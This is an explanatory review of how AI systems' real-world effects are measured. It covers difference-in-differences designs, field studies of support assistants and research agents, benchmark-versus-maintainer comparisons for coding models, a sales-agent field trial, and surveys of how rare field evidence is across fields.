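Comparing the clinics in March would credit the program with saving 17 minutes, but the first group was already 10 minutes faster in January. The before-and-after comparison gives 15 minutes, but the waiting clinics improved too. Economists subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. If T stands for the average in the group that gets the tool and C for the average in the group still waiting, then

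effect = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Here the effect is −15 − (−8) = −7, a saving of 7 minutes. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, such as one group having quicker doctors, and anything that affects both groups equally, such as the end of the flu season.

The method assumes that without the program, both groups would have changed by the same amount. This parallel trends assumption implies that the first clinics would have fallen from 60 minutes to 52 anyway, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in the months before February, and the assumption is more believable if they did. But if managers had also hired extra nurses for the first clinics in February, data from the earlier months would not show it. Or managers might have started with the clinics that had the worst January, which would probably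 have recovered without help.

The assumption also depends on whether the change is measured in minutes or as a percentage. The waiting clinics' time fell by 8 minutes, or about 11%. If the first clinics' time would have fallen by the same percentage without the program, rather than by the same 8 minutes, it would have reached about 53 minutes, which means the program saved 8 minutes rather than 7.

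When groups start using a tool at different times, researchers have to be careful about which groups they compare. Suppose clinic A starts in February and saves 5 minutes that month and 10 the next, as its doctors get used to the tool. Clinic B starts in March and saves 5 minutes that month. Between February and March, both clinics' times fall by 5 minutes, so using A as the control group for B gives an effect of zero, although the tool helped both. Older statistical methods included such comparisons in their averages. Newer ones compare each group only with people who don't have the tool yet or never get it. If every group eventually gets the tool, the comparison ends when the last one does.

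### Customer support workers

The best-known study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, two years before ChatGPT. The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family to suggest replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore.

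Workers with access to the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The first version of the paper gave 14%, the figure quoted in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The least experienced and least skilled workers gained roughly 30%. The best and most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as those with more than six months in the job and no assistant. The likely reason is that the model had learned the habits of the company's best workers, and newcomers picked up those habits by using it.

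The company chose the order of the rollout rather than randomizing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the workers who got the assistant had been improving faster beforehand, and they used one of the newer methods that avoid comparisons with people who already have the tool. They also found that when the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still did better than before they got it, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions. Because workers don't choose when software fails, this evidence is harder to explain away than a comparison between keen and reluctant users.

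Later experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, workers with an AI assistant replied faster, including in later parts of the chat where the assistant was no longer active. The assistant had almost no effect on how likely customers were to rate the chat, which makes the ratings easier to compare. If it had prompted only satisfied customers to respond, satisfaction would have seemed to rise even if nothing else had changed.

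The 15% figure comes from one company and a model that developers replaced long ago. A newer model would probably give better suggestions, but a company today might also have it answer customers directly. That would change the workers' job, so the number of issues each worker resolves would no longer be comparable.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing a company's own research. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, with no human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

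In the September report, OpenAI describes using an AI system, an "agentic classifier", to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. It covered only tasks whose real outcome the company could establish, and grouped them by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI left out uncertain cases, which can greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. The success rate among the clear cases is 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 65%. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October.

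The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If these rates held for two- to four-hour tasks, researchers who had delegated only the second kind would see their success rate rise from 25% to 46% if they switched 39% of their delegated tasks to monitoring, even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which could hide some of the agents' improvement. The agents probably did improve, because the models became much stronger over those months, but these figures don't measure by how much.

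Giving the agents the same set of tasks in both March and October would distinguish between the two explanations. But it would also turn the study back into a test, and the tasks may no longer resemble what researchers need.

Measures of activity rose even faster than success. In October the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said researchers may have been more active, but may also have switched to more expensive models, and that the models' behaviour had changed. In August the company's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science.

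Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure measures Claude's share of the work, not its success rate, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Asking people what they gain

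Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people directly about benefit, which logs don't record. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. METR asked about the value of their work as well as its speed, because saving time on unimportant tasks adds little value.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. One question about value gave a median of 2 times for March 2026, and respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Other questions about value gave medians as low as 1.4 times. METR worded two of the questions so that their answers should be about the same, but they differed noticeably.

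Respondents gave both answers on the same day, so the reported rise from 1.3 to 2 is not a before-and-after measurement. Someone impressed by the current tools may remember the old ones as worse than they were. Respondents also had to imagine doing their present job without AI, and some had not worked without it for a year or more.

METR has its own doubts about the survey. Programmers in its early-2025 experiment felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or they may do different kinds of work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

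METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there the gain seemed to be in quantity or speed rather than value.

Survey estimates of AI's benefits have generally been higher than those from experiments, but METR warns against treating the whole gap as exaggeration. Most of the experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better.

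Surveys can also measure value by asking people what they would give up. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its best agents. But nobody had to give anything up, so METR suggests taking the tools away from some respondents for a month to make people answer more seriously. It also recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of an employee's work more soberly than the employee does.

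### What interviews and case studies can find

Quantitative evaluations cover only what somebody thought to measure, and interviews and observation can show that this was the wrong thing. Ziems and colleagues describe the development of GPTCoach, an LLM that encourages people to exercise. When the developers interviewed health experts, the experts said that they avoid unsolicited advice and help clients work out their own goals, staying "in the passenger seat". An obvious benchmark, which would reward advice that is accurate and suited to the user, would have favoured a system that behaved unlike a good human coach.

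The developers then asked trained experts to review transcripts of the finished system's conversations. More than 93% of the time, the system used strategies that fitted the experts' approach or were neutral. But the experts' comments described important ways it fell short of a skilled human coach that the percentage did not reflect.

Interviews can also help explain a trend. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they were right, the agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as carry them out, a change that would not show up in a completion rate.

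A case study combines several kinds of evidence about one organisation. OpenAI's September report shows that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the company's main technical support channels. They might have been getting answers from agents, asking elsewhere, or giving up. Colleagues said that agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting, several teams saw fewer people at their help sessions, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Together, these observations make it most likely that researchers were getting answers from agents, although none of them would be convincing alone.

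Twelve interviews can't show how common an experience is, and people who agree to talk may be unusually enthusiastic or annoyed. Interviewees can also be wrong about causes. At the hospital, a doctor might say that the notes program saves no time because its drafts are poor, while an observer in the clinic notices that the drafts are fine but arrive after the doctor has started typing. The hospital's logs would show only that the doctor had discarded the drafts.

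## Do laboratory results predict results in real use?

Interviews and field studies take time, so a hospital would prefer to choose a note-taking program from test results alone if they showed how it would do in the clinic. Whether they do depends on what they are meant to predict: a score, a ranking or the direction of an effect. Suppose program A misses 4% of the drugs mentioned in recorded consultations and program B misses 8%. The test predicts the score if A also misses about 4% in the clinic. It predicts the ranking if A still misses fewer than B, even if both do worse than on the recordings. It predicts the direction of an effect if a change that improves results in the laboratory, such as replacing B with A or giving doctors a program where they had none, also improves them in real use.

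A laboratory test may predict some results in real use but not others. For example, it could rank ten programs correctly but fail to show that none of them saves doctors any time. The best way to find out how well laboratory results predict real use is to test the same system in both settings, which few researchers have done.

### The same questions in people's own accounts

Most benchmarks test a model that has no record of any user, but ChatGPT and Gemini may draw on a person's earlier conversations or searches. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, tested how much this matters. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. They also sent the same prompts many times to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with no user history.

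Each of nine prompts was a request for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. For all nine, replies varied more in people's accounts than with the bare models. The bare models recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in the accounts.

Recommendations can reasonably vary because people have different tastes. Variation is more worrying in the four prompts from benchmarks, two on medicine and two on ethics. Across the accounts, the answers to one medical question included all four options, only one of which was correct.

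The study doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose benchmark questions on which the bare models already gave varying answers. Pasting in a stranger's question also isn't how people normally use a chatbot. Personal history may not explain the whole gap, because a chatbot can differ from the bare model in other ways, such as hidden instructions from the developer.

Wang and colleagues also tried to close the gap without real users. They gave the bare models randomly chosen conversations by other people, conversations related to the question, or a short description of an imaginary user. Only the descriptions made the recommendations as varied as those in real accounts, and often more so. But similar variety doesn't guarantee similar answers, and on the medical question the models with descriptions still chose the right answer more consistently than the accounts did.

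The imitated users also affected benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues ran 514 MMLU questions for ten imitated users of each kind. With some kinds, all of Gemini's scores were below its lowest score without a user. The differences were about as large as the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on one leaderboard, and they conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the ranking. The order would change only if personalisation lowered some models' scores more than others', which they did not test on the leading models.

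### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A repair can pass all the tests in SWE-bench Verified even though the project's maintainers would reject it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 repairs by five models without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this correction, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. About half of the repairs that passed the tests would still not have been accepted. The correction is uncertain because, with only 47 repairs,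 the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%.

The ranking changed too. METR estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a person would need.

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
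| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 came second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' reviews, which found more problems with its code quality. METR warns that these times are unstable because the benchmark has few long tasks. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, so the tests did identify the best of the five models.

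This was a judgment study rather than a field study, because the maintainers were making hypothetical decisions about old problems. The models got only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally have a chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and more recent ones may do better.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated how much work such faults create, using 18 tasks from two projects in its early-2025 experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 pieces of code that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. The four that had passed each needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work, about a third of the average time the original programmers had taken. Four is a very small sample, but the extra work may help explain why developers in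 the experiment were slower with AI even though the models did well on benchmarks.

### Notes from mock and real consultations

*We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026) describes two studies by Moramarco and colleagues that most closely match the hospital's problem. In the first, from 2022, clinicians listened to mock consultations with actors, then corrected summaries written by several computer models. The researchers timed the corrections, so they could tell which model's drafts needed the least work.

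Moramarco later studied 20 clinicians who used the final system with real patients for seven months, correcting its drafts during or just after each consultation. Correcting a draft took them 9% less time than writing a summary had taken before they had the system. A clinician who spent an hour a day on summaries would save about five minutes, and Reiter doubts that this would pay for the system. A check of 20 summaries of each kind found slightly fewer mistakes in the corrected drafts, but with so few summaries the difference may be due to chance.

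Both studies measured correction time, but the first compared different systems' drafts, while the second compared correcting a draft with writing from scratch. A model's drafts could easily be the quickest to correct and still save little time over writing from scratch. Only one system was used in the clinic, so nobody knows whether the ranking from the mock consultations would have held there. The 9% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison of a system from 2024 or earlier, and today's models may well save more.

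### A sales agent in both settings

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports laboratory and field results for Javo, an agent that advises customers on shopping and travel websites. Javo scored 7.01 out of 10 on SalesLLM, a benchmark in which models sell to simulated customers. The best general-purpose model scored 6.21, people with one to three years' sales experience scored 6.13, and those with five or more years scored 6.88.

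The field experiment ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent based on GPT-5.2, or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, it also assigned some visitors to the site's own sales staff. Among visitors who started a chat, the share who went on to buy, book or become a likely customer was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2 (95% interval 16.9% to 26.3%). Javo had no detectable advantage over the sales staff (11.26% compared with 11.20%).

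The benchmark therefore predicted which of the two models would sell more, but not how Javo would compare with people. On the benchmark, Javo led the less experienced sellers by slightly more than it led the best model, but in the field it led only the model. The staff had a median of about two years in the job, so they were closer to the less experienced group. One possible reason Javo did not outsell them is that they knew the products and had their usual tools, whereas the sellers in the benchmark had only a product sheet. Javo also told visitors that it was an AI, which may put some people off.

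Ranking two models correctly is also weak evidence for a benchmark, since guessing would be right half the time. Tannenbaum cites a finding from SalesLLM that models' scores with one simulated customer correlated at only 0.24 with their scores with another, though Javo beat the best general-purpose model with both.

The field results warrant caution for several reasons. Tannenbaum runs the company that operates Javo, and many of the websites came through the company's contacts. The paper does not claim that the study was registered, but its appendix lists deviations from a "registered plan". It gives the largest acceptable shortfall against human staff as 10% in one place and 7% in another, although the result meets both limits. The paper is dated October 2026 but counts refunds up to 30 October, which would have left at most a day for the final analysis.

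The revenue figures are also surprising. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2, so the GPT-5.2 agent must have reduced it by about 6% compared with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94). That is possible, but an earlier field experiment that Tannenbaum cites found that a chatbot for shoppers raised sales by 16.3%.

### Higher scores and finished code

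When US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, its users had to switch to other models, mostly Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether this difference mattered in real use. The study used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users with changes among 8,908 developers who had never used the model.

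The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher. Hua also examined five occasions when developers moved to a newer Claude model that scored 5 to 18 points higher on benchmarks. The share merged within seven days fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.9 to a rise of 0.2. Developers who switched completed 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

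These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. More than 90% of the pull requests were already being accepted, so a better model could hardly raise the share. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who submitted the pull request had also accepted it in 95% of cases, usually with nobody else's approval, so acceptance shows little beyond the developer's own satisfaction. The study also couldn't measure how long the work took, so a developer who finished the same number of tasks in less time would show no improvement.

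Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give models tasks that the older model could already do. Pull request descriptions showed no sign that developers were giving the new models harder work. If Hua is right, SWE-Bench Pro may correctly measure an ability that people have not yet found much use for.

Field data can also rank models wrongly. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, the older Opus 4.8 had a 2.6-point higher acceptance rate than Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer on the same project, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found acceptance rates from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code's rate was 59%, far below its rates in Hua's data. These figures reflect who used each agent and on which projects, as well as how good the agent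 was, so a benchmark that ranked the agents differently would not necessarily be wrong.

### Many changes at once

A company that tests every new version of a model both offline and in live A/B tests can check whether the results agree. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 candidate models that suggest a programmer's next edit. They compared scores on five offline benchmarks with what users did, such as accepting or dismissing suggestions. None of the correlations they highlighted was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

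One benchmark replays recorded editing sessions and scores the model's suggestions. Candidate models' scores on it correlated only weakly with how many of their suggestions users accepted (0.25 and 0.05 in the project's two phases). The scores correlated much more strongly with how many suggestions users dismissed (0.84 and 0.60), so the benchmark may have favored models that made more suggestions. A second benchmark, which estimated how often users would accept or reject suggestions, was a better predictor. Models with a higher estimated ratio of acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed in both phases (−0.71 and −0.45).

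Gong and colleagues also ran two live tests of their final model. With the existing editor, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the previous system. After changes to the editor, such as not repeating suggestions the user had ignored, users dismissed 10% fewer. The model was the same in both tests, so no offline test of the model alone could have predicted both results.

Each phase had at most ten completed live tests, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant even without the correction. Measurement error makes a real relationship harder to see. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a formula for this. If r is the correlation between the true effects of changes in the two settings, then

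observed r² = (reliability of the test) × (reliability of the field result) × true r²

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences rather than chance. In Schultzberg's example, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and the true r² is 0.6, so the observed r² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. In terms of r, a strong correlation of 0.77 would appear as a moderate one of 0.49.

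Schultzberg also analysed 183 changes that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. The relationship between offline and live effects was weak even though both were measured precisely, so error does not explain it. A cautious rule for releasing changes on offline results alone would have sent all 183 to a live test. *A/B Agent* (2026) found a much stronger relationship, a correlation of 0.67 between an LLM's overall ratings of product strategies and the results of live tests. The strategies may have differed more in quality than successive versions of one model do, which would make good and bad ones easier to tell apart.

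Schultzberg points out that a change which raises a benchmark score may not improve the outcome, even if the benchmark has passed the usual checks, such as agreeing with experts' ratings of individual outputs or ranking models as people do. For example, if patients with fuller notes recover faster only because careful doctors write fuller notes, a program that lengthened the notes wouldn't speed recovery.

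Users also adapt their prompts to the model they have. They might ask a better model harder questions, for example, as OpenAI's researchers may have done with their agents. A benchmark instead gives every model the same prompts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that a benchmark is guaranteed to rank models in the same order as a live test only if the changes in people's prompts meet certain conditions.

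### How few pairs there are

The comparisons so far test different kinds of prediction, and most of them test only one or two.

| Comparison | Same score? | Same ranking? | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (Wang and colleagues) | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Code repairs (METR) | No, 24 points lower with maintainers | Same winner, but GPT-5 fell to joint last | Not tested in the field |
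| Consultation notes (Moramarco) | Not comparable | Not tested, as one system was deployed | Some time saved in the clinic, but no equivalent laboratory comparison |
| Sales agent (Tannenbaum) | Not comparable | Yes against a model, no against people | Yes for replacing GPT-5.2 with Javo |
| Coding models (Hua) | Not comparable | No detectable difference in the field | No detectable improvement |
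| Copilot candidates (Gong and colleagues) | Not comparable | Not tested directly | Weak and uncertain |

Good laboratory results also did not fully carry over to real use in the medical advice experiment, AI Consult and Project Vend. Together these make fewer than ten comparisons, mostly about programming, medicine and sales. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks by how well they predict later results, but it has no data yet linking its rankings to results in use.

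The comparisons are not a random sample either. Researchers may be more likely to study and publish a surprising gap than an unsurprising match, while companies have reason to publish successes. Developers also tend to run live tests only on systems that have done well offline. For example, Reiter quotes a 2024 paper on a system for finding delivery addresses, whose developers began their live test after seeing significant improvements in simulations.

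This selection weakens the correlation between offline and live results. If a university admits only applicants with high exam marks, those marks will predict grades less well among its students than they would have among all applicants. Similarly, a benchmark that hardly distinguishes between 20 good candidates may still distinguish good models from bad ones.

### The case for laboratory tests

Failing a test can be more informative than passing it. METR had maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a repair for only one of the problems. METR did not choose the repairs at random, and OpenAI found that some tests reject correct solutions. But if METR's figure is roughly right, a model that fails most of the tests will rarely produce code that maintainers want, though passing them does not show that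 a model will.

Small tests can also catch faults that don't show up in the average results of a live test. Gong and colleagues used 19 cases to check for known problems, such as duplicated code. Scores on these cases hardly predicted how much suggested code users kept, but they helped the team reject versions with faults that weren't visible in the live results. Even after this screening, the team stopped four of its 24 live experiments early, mostly because the new model was clearly doing worse.

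Before any doctor tries the programs, a hospital could use recordings in the same way to reject those that often leave out allergies. For this, results on the recordings need only roughly predict results in the clinic. They would have to predict them much more closely for the hospital to choose between a program that misses 2% of drugs on the recordings and one that misses 3%.

The gap may also shrink as models improve, because a better model can ask for missing information or follow a project's conventions without being told. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in the quality of its code. But across the five models, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than approval by maintainers. That trend is uncertain, and it was smaller and far from statistically significant among models that led the field at release.

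Better models should matter more once people give them work that the old ones couldn't do. Hua cites an experiment with assigned tasks in which each year of model progress cut the time people needed by about 8%. Developers who choose their own tasks may take longer to benefit, because they first have to discover what the new model can do. In Hua's study, they had a week to do this after each upgrade.

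## How rare is field evidence, and why?

Researchers can compare laboratory results with results in real use only where someone has done a field study, and field studies are rare. Reviewers in several subjects have counted them, and the share they found ranges from less than one paper in a thousand to more than one in four, mostly because the reviewers counted different things.

### The counts

The lowest figure comes from research on language processing. Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for impact data, which measure how a system in real use affects something that matters to its users, such as a shop's sales or the time doctors spend on summaries. The archive held 105,850 papers in March 2025. Terms such as "deployed" and "A/B test" appeared in the titles or abstracts of 537 papers, and 41 of these had impact data. Reiter had also read all 122 abstracts from a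 2024 conference's industry track, which is meant for practical applications, and found four more papers that the search terms had missed. The total was 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

The search probably missed other papers too. In the industry track, the search terms found six of the ten papers with impact data. If they found 60% everywhere, the 41 papers they found would be part of a total of about 68, or 0.06%. Reiter's best estimate is 0.1%, with a range from 0.05% to 0.2%.

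In medicine, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data, or 0.4% of all the studies, were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30. How often LLMs outperformed people depended strongly on how realistic the task was, so the mix of study designs affects the overall results.

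Field evidence makes up a much larger share of research on programmers. Mohamed, Assi and Guizani (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity*, reviewed 39 peer-reviewed studies published up to December 2024 and sorted them by Stol and Fitzgerald's eight research strategies. Fifteen (38%) were laboratory experiments, nine (23%) were field studies and two (5%) were field experiments. The others were experimental simulations, sample studies and judgment studies.

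Two narrower reviews fall in between. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 187 studies of LLMs in eye care up to November 2024, four of which tested a model in a working clinic. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews 66 papers on using LLMs to help run buildings' heating, ventilation and cooling. Four of the papers describe pilots in real buildings, with two covering the same pilot, and none describes a system in routine operation.

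| Subject | Studies or papers reviewed | Closest to real use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing (Reiter) | 105,850 | 45 with impact data | 0.04% |
| Clinical medicine (Chen and colleagues) | 4,609 | 19 prospective randomised trials | 0.4% |
| Eye care (Zhang and colleagues) | 187 | 4 in working clinics | 2% |
| Building energy (*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*) | 66 | 4 describing pilots | 6% |
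| Programmers' productivity (Mohamed and colleagues) | 39 | 11 field studies and field experiments | 28% |

### Why the shares differ

The reviews differ most in their denominators. The ACL Anthology goes back decades and includes theory and models that nobody meant to deploy. Age is not the main reason its share of papers with impact data is low, because the share is also low among recent papers. Reiter knew of 11 papers with impact data among the roughly 3,000 at the 2024 conference whose industry track Reiter examined, or 0.37%.

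Mohamed and colleagues, by contrast, included only studies of how AI affects developers' productivity. That rule excludes papers that only test whether a model can write correct code, which make up much of the research on LLMs and programming. Including them would have put the field share far below 28%.

Reviewers also disagree about which studies to count. The field studies of programmers relied mainly on surveys, interviews and users' comments. One compared a software company's output and task times before and after it introduced GitHub Copilot, but most of the studies that timed people's work were laboratory experiments. Reiter left out papers with only qualitative findings, so a count like Reiter's would exclude some of the studies that raise the share for programmers.

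In medicine, running a model on stored patient records is a laboratory test, though the use of patient data is easily mistaken for field evidence. Zhang and colleagues recorded data source and setting separately, and found that 45 of the 187 eye-care studies used real patient data but only four took place in real clinical settings. The 1,048 medical studies with patient data are therefore an upper limit on the number of field studies in that review, and the 19 randomised trials are a lower limit, because a field study doesn't have to be randomised.

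A randomised trial doesn't have to take place in the field, either. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 randomised trials of generative AI for medical purposes, almost four times as many as Chen and colleagues did. Of the 74 reports on these trials (one trial produced two), 17 describe trials that used written cases or standardised scenarios, like the ones in which physicians diagnosed patients on paper. Many of the other trials gave health information to the public rather than helping clinicians treat patients.

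The later search date also explains part of the gap. Ko and colleagues searched up to 3 April 2026, about half a year after the period that Chen and colleagues covered. They found two reports from 2023, eight from 2024, 39 from 2025 and 25 from roughly the first three months of 2026, a pace of about 100 a year. With growth this fast, any count is out of date by the time it is published, and their review came out in late October, almost seven months after the search.

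Research on AI in education is also growing quickly. In a November 2026 update on AI in schools, Walker, Fesler and colleagues examined a collection of 1,686 papers, double the size it had been at their previous review. The number with strong causal evidence had risen from 20 to 52, about 3% of the collection. Not all 52 are field studies, since an experiment in which students learn set material with a chatbot can meet the standard without taking place in an ordinary class.

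All these reviews count publications rather than studies. Large technology companies run thousands of A/B tests, as List noted, but Reiter found only 37 in the whole archive. Nobody outside the companies knows how many unpublished tests involve language models, so the counts are a better measure of how little field evidence is public than of how much exists.

### What remains under a strict definition

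*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter standard than most reviews. It included only peer-reviewed studies in which an LLM was part of live clinical work, and excluded simulations, written cases and tests on stored data. Its search, which ran to April 2025, found four studies that qualified.

In the largest study, researchers randomly assigned 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres to a reception desk staffed by nurses alone or by nurses with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. With the chatbot, 3.2% of patients had to repeat a question, compared with 14.4% without it, and patients were more satisfied. In another study, clinicians received draft replies to patients' messages. They used only 20% of the drafts and saved no significant time, although they reported less strain. At a Chinese hospital, a model cut the time needed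 to transcribe data by 81%, but the researchers did not report the number of patients.

The remaining study, of 244 people in group therapy in the UK, was the only one to report whether patients got better. Those who used a support tool based on GPT-4 recovered more often than those given standard worksheets, and their dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower. But only 19.3% were still using the tool by the sixth week. People who kept using it did better than those who stopped, but this could be because patients who are recovering find it easier to keep using it.

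The count of four is probably too low even for that date, because Artsi and colleagues searched for phrases such as "routine practice" and "workflow integration", and acknowledge that they may have missed studies that described their setting in other words. The studies of AI Consult in Kenya appeared later and would add to the count. Still, the evidence was thin more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and all four studies tested models that developers have since replaced.

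### Money, permission and access

Reiter names cost, duration and the need for a partner as barriers to field studies. A researcher can test a model on a benchmark with a computer and enough money to run the model, but to find out whether the notes program shortens doctors' days, they need a hospital willing to install it and somebody there to keep it working.

Two trials show the labour involved. The only clinical trial Reiter found in the archive was one of Reiter's own, from 2001, long before LLMs. It tested a computer program that wrote personalised letters advising people to stop smoking. The researchers recruited 2,553 smokers, waited six months, asked who had stopped and checked the answers with saliva tests. The personalised letters worked no better than a standard letter. In the AI Consult trial, research assistants screened 17,626 patients to enrol fewer than 10,000, and when a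 follow-up call went unanswered, they called again every day.

Field studies are well known to take a lot of work, but nobody has measured how many studies this prevents. Reiter points out that 71% of the papers with impact data appeared in industry tracks, where authors often have a deployed system and the staff to measure its effects. This is only weak evidence that the workload keeps field studies rare, because industry tracks ask for papers on practical applications and would contain more papers with impact data anyway. The small size of the trials that do take place may be better evidence. Half of the medical trials that Ko and colleagues found had 100 participants or fewer.

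Medical studies also need several kinds of permission. Agweyu and colleagues obtained approval for the AI Consult trial from an ethics committee, two county governments and Kenya's national science commission. The country's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit, so they did not need its approval. Clinicians and patients had to consent in writing, and software removed names and other identifying details before any text reached the model. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

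Consent still caused problems after the trial began. In 570 consultations, about 5% of those recruited, the patient saw a clinician who had not agreed to take part, because shifts changed or patients asked for someone else. A test on stored records avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the records in advance.

Artsi and colleagues add that regulators may classify an LLM tool as a medical device, which brings a long approval process and checks at each hospital. It is reasonable to infer that these requirements, which protect patients, have kept many medical studies from starting. But they can't explain why field experiments are also scarce in programming, where code editors don't need regulatory approval.

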